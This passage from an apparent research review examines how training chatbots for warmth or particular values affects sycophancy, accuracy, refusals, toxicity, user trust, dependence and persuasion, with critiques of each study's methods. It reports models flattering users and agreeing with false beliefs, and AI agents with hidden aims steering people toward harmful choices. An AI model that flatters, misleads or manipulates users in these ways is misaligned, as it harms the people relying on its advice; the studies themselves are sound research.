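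Kang and colleagues used these changes to map which values seemed to influence which others. When a role changed one value in Gemma, 69% of the values that their map linked to it also changed. A comparison map that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory did worse, at 51%. But 56% of the values that Kang and colleagues' map did not link to the first value changed too, so even the better map was only a rough guide to side effects.

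### More validation, but not a test of sycophancy

Arora and colleagues measured anthropomorphic language with a benchmark called AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours, including claims to have emotions, a personal history or a body, and ways of building a relationship with the user. For example, a prompt might describe a user's difficult experience and ask whether the chatbot can relate to it. An LLM judge then checks whether the chatbot claims to have had a similar experience.

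Training for any of the 15 values increased empathy and validation, but the effect on some other human-like behaviours depended on the value. Models trained for empathy claimed more often to be sentient and to have emotions, and training Mistral's instruct model for humour made it claim more often to have a physical form. Expressions of desire fell for every value. The researchers attribute this to the original models' already high scores.

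Training for values as different as legality and humour made models more validating, which suggests that something shared by all the training contributed, such as the conversational style of the preference data. Arora and colleagues compared each trained model with the original one. To isolate the effect of the values, they would also need a model trained on randomly chosen preference pairs and given an equally long prompt with no value in it.

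They also describe the models as more sycophantic, but infer this from validation rather than testing it directly. The benchmark defines validation as affirming a user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate and worthwhile. If the woman whose sister has stopped calling says she feels hurt, a chatbot can validate the feeling without taking her side. If she says her sister is a narcissist, agreeing would also count as validation and might well be sycophantic. A rise in the overall score doesn't show which kind of reply became more common.

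Arora and colleagues used ordinary knowledge tests rather than testing directly whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, or on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the average change ranged from −5.6 for Llama's base model to +4.2 for its instruct version. Training for honesty in particular tended to raise the scores of instruct models.

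### What happened when models became warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran that direct test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, so it overlaps with empathy but also includes friendliness and an informal tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

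The models answered questions in their own words about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong in 4% to 35% of cases, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on every task, and their error rate was 4.9 percentage points higher on general knowledge and 8.6 points higher on medicine.

The researchers repeated the questions with additions to the user's message. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, but the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original ones.

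| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no clear difference. In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors increased by 10 to 30 points. No average in the table exceeds 12.1, so the higher figures presumably describe particular models or tasks.

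Not all of the 11 extra points for a false belief are due to sycophancy, because warm models made more mistakes even when the user had expressed no belief. The part that comes from the belief is

S = (W₁ − W₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

where W₁ and W₀ are the warm models' error rates with and without the false belief, and O₁ and O₀ are the original models' rates. This equals the gap between warm and original models when the user states a false belief, minus the gap when the user doesn't. The second gap was 6.8 points in this analysis, so S is about 4 points. Warmth did make the models more sycophantic, but more than half of the extra errors reflect a general loss of accuracy.

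Ibrahim's and Arora's teams got mostly similar results on the tests they share, although that loss seems to conflict with the stable scores that Arora's team reports. Ibrahim's warm models also kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The results differ mainly on TruthfulQA, which the two teams also ran differently. A developer who checked only MMLU and GSM8K would probably have missed the problem in both studies. To explain its stable scores, Arora's team suggests that its training data protected accuracy because the data's creators designed it to improve answers, whereas Ibrahim's team used synthetic rewrites.

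### Was warmth itself the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 7.0 points higher.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and the larger Llama on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. If the conversations or the fine-tuning process alone had caused the errors, the cold models should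 have deteriorated too.

The cold style is not a neutral comparison, though, because directness may itself improve accuracy and so hide damage caused by the fine-tuning data. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the decline may come from the difference between that data and what the model learned before, and that researchers need a model trained on the same data with no particular tone. The study adds this control and also tests warmth in prompts and in reinforcement learning. Some of its prompts call for warmth only where the context suits it, which would be closer to how a good counsellor behaves than constant warmth.

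Accuracy also tended to fall when Ibrahim and colleagues instructed the models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, though by less and not in every case. When the question contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. The fine-tuning data are therefore unlikely to explain all of the accuracy lost in the fine-tuned models.

Models given more agreeable personas also tend to be more sycophantic, with exceptions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small models personas that varied in agreeableness. Nine of the models were more sycophantic when their personas were more agreeable, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B the relationship was reversed (−0.48), and Qwen3 0.6B was sycophantic every time, whatever its persona. In CIVA, residents prompted to value benevolence also sent more messages that the judge considered sycophantic.

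Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for this. In human writing, warmth often comes with white lies and softened criticism, so a model that learns the tone may learn these habits too. People who rate answers may also reward warmth over correctness without noticing. Either way, training a model to sound kind would strengthen a pattern it had already learned.

### Which values changed refusals?

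A supportive chatbot should also refuse to help users harm themselves or others. Arora and colleagues gave their models 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and had an LLM judge decide whether each model made a reasonable attempt to comply. Models induced to express empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, while those induced to express deception or violence refused less often.

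Creativity had the worst effect, lowering refusals even more than deception and violence did. The researchers don't explain why. Many harmful requests are for a piece of writing, so a model told to be creative may focus on the writing and overlook its purpose. The comparison is also uneven, because the training data had 30,779 pairs for creativity but only 637 for violence and 1,780 for deception. With more data, violence might have had a larger effect.

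More refusals are an improvement only if the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. AdvBench contains only harmful instructions, so it can't show whether the empathetic models also refused legitimate questions, such as those about medication.

### Schwartz values and harmful text

Training for some of Schwartz's values can make a model less safe. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the 2023 model Llama-2 7B on 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, giving top priority to one value or one of Schwartz's four groups of values and the lowest priority to everything else. The other 140 came from European Social Survey respondents whose values were closest to those extremes. Each model first learned to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to predict how far it would agree with statements about values.

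The researchers gave the models unfinished sentences and measured how often they produced a toxic continuation or a negative statement about a social group.

| Version of Llama-2 7B | Toxic | Negative about a group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on a value profile (average) | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| Trained to summarise chats | 17.6% | 22.4% |
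| Trained to follow instructions (Alpaca data) | 4.9% | 15.9% |

Value training clearly increased toxicity. It also increased negative statements, but training a model to summarise chats increased them even more. Almost none of the value training data was toxic. Of more than 8,000 samples, only five scored above 50% on a toxicity scale and none above 70%. But the data consisted of arguments about social issues, and no comparison model was trained on the same arguments without a value profile. Practice in taking sides might therefore have contributed to the toxicity, regardless of which values the model was trained on.

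Choi and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a model trained on a set of values tends to behave like a person who holds them. Across the 154 models, hedonism was associated with more harmful answers about sex and physical harm, and they cite studies that link hedonism in people to delinquency and risky behaviour. Achievement was associated with less hate speech, perhaps because people who want social success avoid behaviour that society condemns.

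Power is harder to explain this way. It was associated with more hate speech, as the psychology would predict, but with less deception, violence and invasion of privacy. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where arguments that expressed power often included the claim that violence must be prevented. That may be right, but it is hard to disprove an explanation that uses psychology for one result and the data for the opposite result. The analysis also covers 250 associations, between ten values and 25 categories of harm across two benchmarks. About a dozen of these would pass an ordinary significance test by chance.

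As a remedy, the researchers also tried telling models to disregard a value associated with a particular harm, and compared this with an ordinary instruction to be safe. The table gives the average harmfulness of the value-trained models' answers, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Harmful requests about | Value to disregard | No extra prompt | Safety prompt | Value prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
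| Adult content | Self-direction | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception | Universalism | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning | Universalism | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

Telling the models to disregard the value worked better than asking for safety in all three cases. Choi and colleagues did not test an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so the choice of value may not have mattered. For three newer models with no value training, the safety prompt worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Disregarding universalism would also be an awkward remedy for a supportive chatbot, since universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people.

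The original model already had few safeguards. Without an extra prompt, it scored 4.31, 3.51 and 3.94 on the same three kinds of request, slightly worse than the value-trained models. So although value training made Llama-2 more likely to continue a sentence offensively, it did not make it more likely to carry out these harmful instructions.

### Why refusals and validation can both rise

Suppose the woman whose sister has stopped calling asks the chatbot to write a message pretending to come from a hospital, so that her sister will call back. A chatbot trained for empathy might refuse because the message would frighten the sister, and it could add warmly that it understands how much the woman misses her. The woman then says that her sister has obviously never cared about her, and the chatbot agrees. In one conversation, it has refused a harmful request and endorsed a claim it could not check.

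Arora and colleagues found that empathy raised both refusals and validation. These results don't contradict each other, because refusing a harmful request and avoiding sycophancy require different skills. The model has to recognise a harmful purpose in order to refuse, and that purpose is usually obvious in AdvBench. Avoiding sycophancy means disagreeing with someone whose purpose is innocent and who may be upset. Concern for other people's welfare can support a refusal, but concern for the user's feelings can make disagreement harder.

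Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did, even though they made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs. A good score on a refusal test is therefore no evidence that a chatbot will give a sad user correct information.

### How commercial chatbots may differ

Arora and colleagues trained models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Choi and colleagues trained only one model, with 7 billion. Ibrahim's team found the same loss of accuracy in GPT-4o, so the effect is not confined to small models. But none of the three studies shows how large it would be in a current system.

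Large companies also don't usually train a model for only one value. They combine many kinds of examples and rewards in several stages, and a later stage may repair damage from an earlier one. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial training may be more sophisticated than theirs, and that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. Their results probably apply more directly to small companies that build companion apps by fine-tuning an existing model, since these companies are likely to use similar methods.

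The researchers' test questions also had clear answers, but someone seeking support may ask a question without one, such as how to handle a relationship. They report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Only experiments with users can show whether such replies change what people believe or do.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they tested neither idea. As a first test, researchers could use Arora and colleagues' method to select pairs of answers in which the preferred one is empathetic and honest and the other is neither, then compare the resulting model with one trained for empathy alone. If the first model comforted sad users equally well but corrected more of their false beliefs, developers would have good reason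 to train for the two values together.

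## Experiments with people who use supportive chatbots

A woman whose chatbot agrees that her sister never cared about her may feel comforted for an evening, or she may give up on her sister for good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who sought advice about a conflict with someone they knew.

### Advice that takes the user's side

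Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to have behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Two experiments, with 804 and 801 people, used four conflicts adapted from such posts. Participants imagined being the author and read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

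Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
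| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the approval rather than the disapproval. In the live chat, the figures imply average ratings of about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without talking to anyone, the disapproving chatbot caused the entire gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

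It is also unclear who was right in the live conflicts. For the Reddit posts, the community had judged the posters to be wrong, so greater conviction was a mistake by that standard. But some of the people who discussed their own conflicts had probably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot had instructions to find fault with them anyway.

Warm phrases such as "I'm here for you" made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI system had written it, but its approval affected their judgement about as much either way. Removing the friendly phrases while keeping the agreement would therefore probably not solve the problem, and neither would labelling the adviser as an AI system.

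### Is agreeable advice worse than no advice?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic.

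The researchers measured polarisation as

P = (average choice of people leaning up) − (average choice of people leaning down)

Suppose people who lean towards generosity send a stranger $5 on average and the others send $1, so P is 4. If a chat changes these averages to $4.50 and $1.50, P falls to 3, and the two groups have moved closer together.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, chatting with it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. However, 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chats would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

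With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap in favour of supporting arguments rose to 59 points and most of the benefit disappeared, but people's choices were not detectably more polarised than without a chat. Most likely, agreement moves people towards their first idea and information moves them away from it. An agreeable adviser can still do more good than harm if it mentions one consideration the user had overlooked.

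This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, since more sycophancy moved people towards their initial position in both studies. But the decisions were very different. Someone choosing investments has little reason to defend their character, and a chatbot can supply facts about investments that it doesn't have about the other person in a user's conflict. The improvement in economic decisions therefore doesn't show that agreeable advice about relationships is harmless. To find out, researchers could repeat the live chat experiment and add a comparison group whose members think about their conflicts alone for the same length of time.

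Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. In tasks without a correct answer, this is weak evidence of better decisions, because flattery alone could raise confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) separated confidence from success by recording both whether people found a hidden rule and how confident they became. Its 557 participants tried to discover the rule with a chatbot that confirmed their guesses, one that gave them evidence against their guesses, or an ordinary one.

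### Do users want to be flattered?

Users seem to dislike chatbots that contradict them, but they don't necessarily want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, for up to seven turns each. In another, 198 people received feedback on two emails they had drafted.

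The researchers had previously tested the versions on questions about common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for another answer. The accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

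The versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed moderate differences. An LLM graded the emails, so the result for email quality depends partly on how that LLM judges writing. The accuracy scores come from the benchmark, not the conversations, so they can't show that the participants who trusted the ordinary version more were following worse advice.

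Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the more sycophantic chatbot, but they compared it with one that told people they had behaved badly. Together, the results suggest that people prefer a moderate level of agreement, which ordinary chatbots may already provide.

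People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. But when participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the chatbot in their own words, they called the approving and disapproving versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Users may take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that they have a good case.

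### Warmth, shared values and trust

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Greater competence steadily raised trust, while greater warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human and the relationship closer. The experiment also separated affective empathy, which responds to a person's feelings with feeling, from cognitive empathy, which shows an understanding of the person's point of view. Affective empathy mostly made the chatbot seem more human, while cognitive empathy affected trust.

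People may also trust an agent more when its values resemble their own, as Mehrotra and colleagues found in work cited by *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). Sakamoto and colleagues found the same pattern between LLM agents. The 2025 paper also cites a restaurant-ranking experiment by Ruijten in which dominant people preferred a dominant system and submissive people a submissive one. The match made the system more popular but no more persuasive, so an adviser's similarity to a user may not make its advice more influential.

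People's stated trust may also differ from their behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, notes that people tend to report more trust in humanlike agents, but that this doesn't always match how much they trust the agents' advice in practical tasks. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) therefore measured both kinds of trust in several countries. Participants answered questions about trust and played the trust game as the trustor, with an AI system as the trustee and points worth real money. Humanlike design made the system seem more human in every country, but its effects on trust varied between countries.

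Even the trust game does not measure reliance on advice. Participants knew that the system was trying to maximise its own points, so those who sent it money were betting on its generosity. Someone might do that and still check what the system says about a drug dose.

### Do users follow the right answers?

To tell whether users trust a chatbot too much or too little, researchers need to know how often it is right. Suppose two chatbots are each right 70% of the time, and users follow the plain one's advice in 70% of cases and the warm one's in 85%. Users would seem to trust the plain chatbot the right amount and the warm one too much.

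But the share of answers that users follow is

F = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the chatbot's accuracy, a is the share of its right answers that users follow, and b is the share of its wrong answers that they follow. Many combinations of a and b give the same F. The table shows some of them for 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

| Chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | a − b, in percentage points |
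|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, best case | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Plain, users can't tell right from wrong | 49 | 21 | 0 |
| Plain, worst case | 40 | 30 | −43 |
| Warm, best case | 70 | 15 | 50 |
| Warm, worst case | 55 | 30 | −21 |

Even if people follow a chatbot as often as it is right, they may not be following it at the right times. Suppose the plain chatbot gives 100 answers and 70 are right. Users who follow only the right answers follow it 70% of the time, but so do users who follow all 30 wrong answers and only 40 of the right ones.

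At a rate of 85%, users of the warm chatbot must have followed at least 15 wrong answers, since only 70 were right. They could still have the better outcome, because following 70 right answers and 15 wrong ones is better on both counts than following 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones. To compare the chatbots, researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied ASHAs, India's community health workers. In cases with little ambiguity, the workers could tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, following 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice.

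Workers followed 90% of the incorrect advice from a chatbot styled as a friend, significantly more than with a neutral chatbot. The friendly chatbot's score for calibrated trust was −15%, while the best score in the study was 81.4%. If the score is the percentage of correct advice followed minus the percentage of incorrect advice followed, as it appears to be, workers followed only 75% of the friendly chatbot's correct advice and would have done better by choosing at random whether to follow its advice. Its score did not differ significantly from the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.095), so the evidence that the friendly style increased reliance on errors is stronger than the evidence that it made workers worse at telling good advice from bad.

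People may not know that warmth affects them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied when people check a chatbot's answers, and only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments. Three saw it as a reason for trust, while four objected to it, one of them because the chatbot was often wrong despite its cheerful manner. More participants said that they generally trusted chatbots (19) or distrusted them (31). Such comments can't rule out an influence that people don't notice, so researchers also have to record which answers people check.

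### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Researchers need to follow users over repeated conversations to see whether they become attached to a chatbot, or whether its comfort wears off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and claims about their own lives, while others avoided one.

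The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. In simplified form,

h′ = h + λv

where h is the original activity, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At 0, the model behaves normally. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, the vector allows small, regular changes in dose, and participants can't easily talk the model out of it.

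The table compares all the relationship-seeking versions with all the relationship-avoiding ones. Each difference is in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no detectable effect) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
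| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, because people tired of them and came to like the colder ones better. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period. People found a moderate dose of about 0.5 most appealing, and the warmest version put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a version with a dose of 0.28.

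The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The trial was large, and the 95% interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so even a modest average benefit or harm is unlikely. Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (−0.06 standard deviations).

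Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also had emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11. But the researchers measured wanting by how sad people were at the end of conversations, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Some of them may have been sad that a pleasant study was ending, rather than becoming dependent.

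At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The goodbyes are a useful check on the ratings because they are actions, though small ones. Politeness may explain some of them, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

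### Loneliness and heavy use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how voice and conversation topic affect users. They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

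The differences between groups were small. On a four-point loneliness scale, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower at the end than those who used text, and people who used the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower. The engaging voice also lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Compared with free choice of topic, personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered dependence by 0.06 points.

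Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much time people spent with the chatbot, which makes the results for voice harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. People who used the chatbot for longer tended to have worse outcomes, so if the voice caused the extra use, the adjustment could hide part of its harm.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more. This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonelier, because nobody assigned them to use it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone who lost a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore used the chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and they mention holidays and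 the change of season as other possible causes.

### Who benefits?

Comparing a companion chatbot with another daily activity comes closer to showing whether companionship helps. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or played word games every day for 21 days. Both activities had similar websites, rewards and advertisements, so any difference between the groups would probably have come from the companionship. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial showed no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

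Comparing two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Some people may also have gained more than others. Users who wanted social contact attributed more human qualities to Replika, and users who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their dealings with people. However, the trial did not assign anyone to see Replika as human, and people who enjoy a chatbot may both see it as more human and credit it with improving their lives.

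Other research has been more positive. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and one in which they may have helped to prevent suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress and therefore deserve careful study. The average results of the longer trials don't contradict this, because Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, where many people have little distress to relieve. They also note that their results don't apply to chatbots trained for therapy.

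The mood benefit they found is also real, though small. Someone who can't sleep at three in the morning may value feeling better for half an hour, even if a questionnaire shows no change a month later. To find out who benefits most, researchers could recruit people who are already lonely and randomly assign them to a supportive chatbot, a plain one, regular contact with another person, or no new activity. They could then track how lonely the participants feel and how often they see other people over a year.

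### Can chatbots out-persuade people?

A chatbot that users like and trust may also be able to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political subject.

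| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with control (points) | Further change achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

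In a separate experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. Real donations are better evidence than a rating, but people may be more careful with larger sums.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A companion that talks to someone every day could renew its influence, but these experiments didn't test this. The models were also following instructions to persuade, so the results don't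 show that a supportive chatbot will try to persuade its users unprompted.

### When persuasion is manipulation

None of these figures measures manipulation. A donation may be just as large whether the chatbot truthfully says what the money pays for, makes up numbers, or suggests that refusing would hurt its feelings. So researchers also have to examine how the chatbot brought about the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in the conversations and found that the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The total explained 89% of the variation between groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for accurate claims. People could also barely detect inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the suspicion that the other side had lied or made things up. This is some evidence that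 a chatbot can mislead people by giving many reasons, without emotional pressure and without their noticing.

Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people made financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, with advice from AI agents. Some of the agents had a hidden aim of steering participants towards harmful options, and participants were susceptible to this. Agents given only the hidden aim were about as effective as agents also given established psychological strategies, though with so few participants the trial could have missed a moderate difference between the two. If the result holds, someone could use a model to manipulate users without any expertise in psychology, because the model can work out the tactics itself.

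An agent's hidden aim and its tactics still need separate tests, since an agent can pursue a harmful aim with true but selective reasons, or a harmless one with emotional pressure. Companion chatbots would be well suited to studying emotional pressure. When a user says goodnight, one version could say goodnight too, a second could truthfully mention that the plan the user asked for is unfinished, and a third could say that it will be lonely. If the second and third versions kept people talking equally long, they would be equally persuasive, but only the third would be manipulative. The researchers could then tell participants which version they had talked to and ask whether they were still glad they had stayed.

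## Observations of agents and chatbots in real use

Companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of conversations in which users, rather than researchers, chose what to discuss. These records can show which values a model expresses in ordinary use and how often a problem occurs. Outsiders rarely see them, so the company that built the model usually also decides what to count.

### Values in conversations with Claude

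In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in February 2025. A language model first removed conversations that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in Claude's replies, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a reply. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, that could count as "personal agency". To protect privacy, the model listed users' values only if the users had stated them openly.

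The table shows the percentage of the 308,210 conversations in which some of the most common values appeared. A dash means the value was not among the ten that users stated most often.

| Value | In Claude's replies | Stated by users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | – |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | – |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
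| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's most common values are qualities of good service, whereas experimenters assign simulated residents values such as benevolence or power. All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent among the 3,307 labels, but values related to practical work and knowledge made up more than half of all mentions. A questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values would therefore have missed much of what Claude expressed.

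The labels partly reflect the method, because almost any reply from an assistant could count as helpful. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a Claude model may be biased towards finding helpfulness in Claude's replies. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the extracted values in a sample, but agreeing that a label fits is easier than choosing the same label independently.

To see which values went with which tasks, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would do so by chance:

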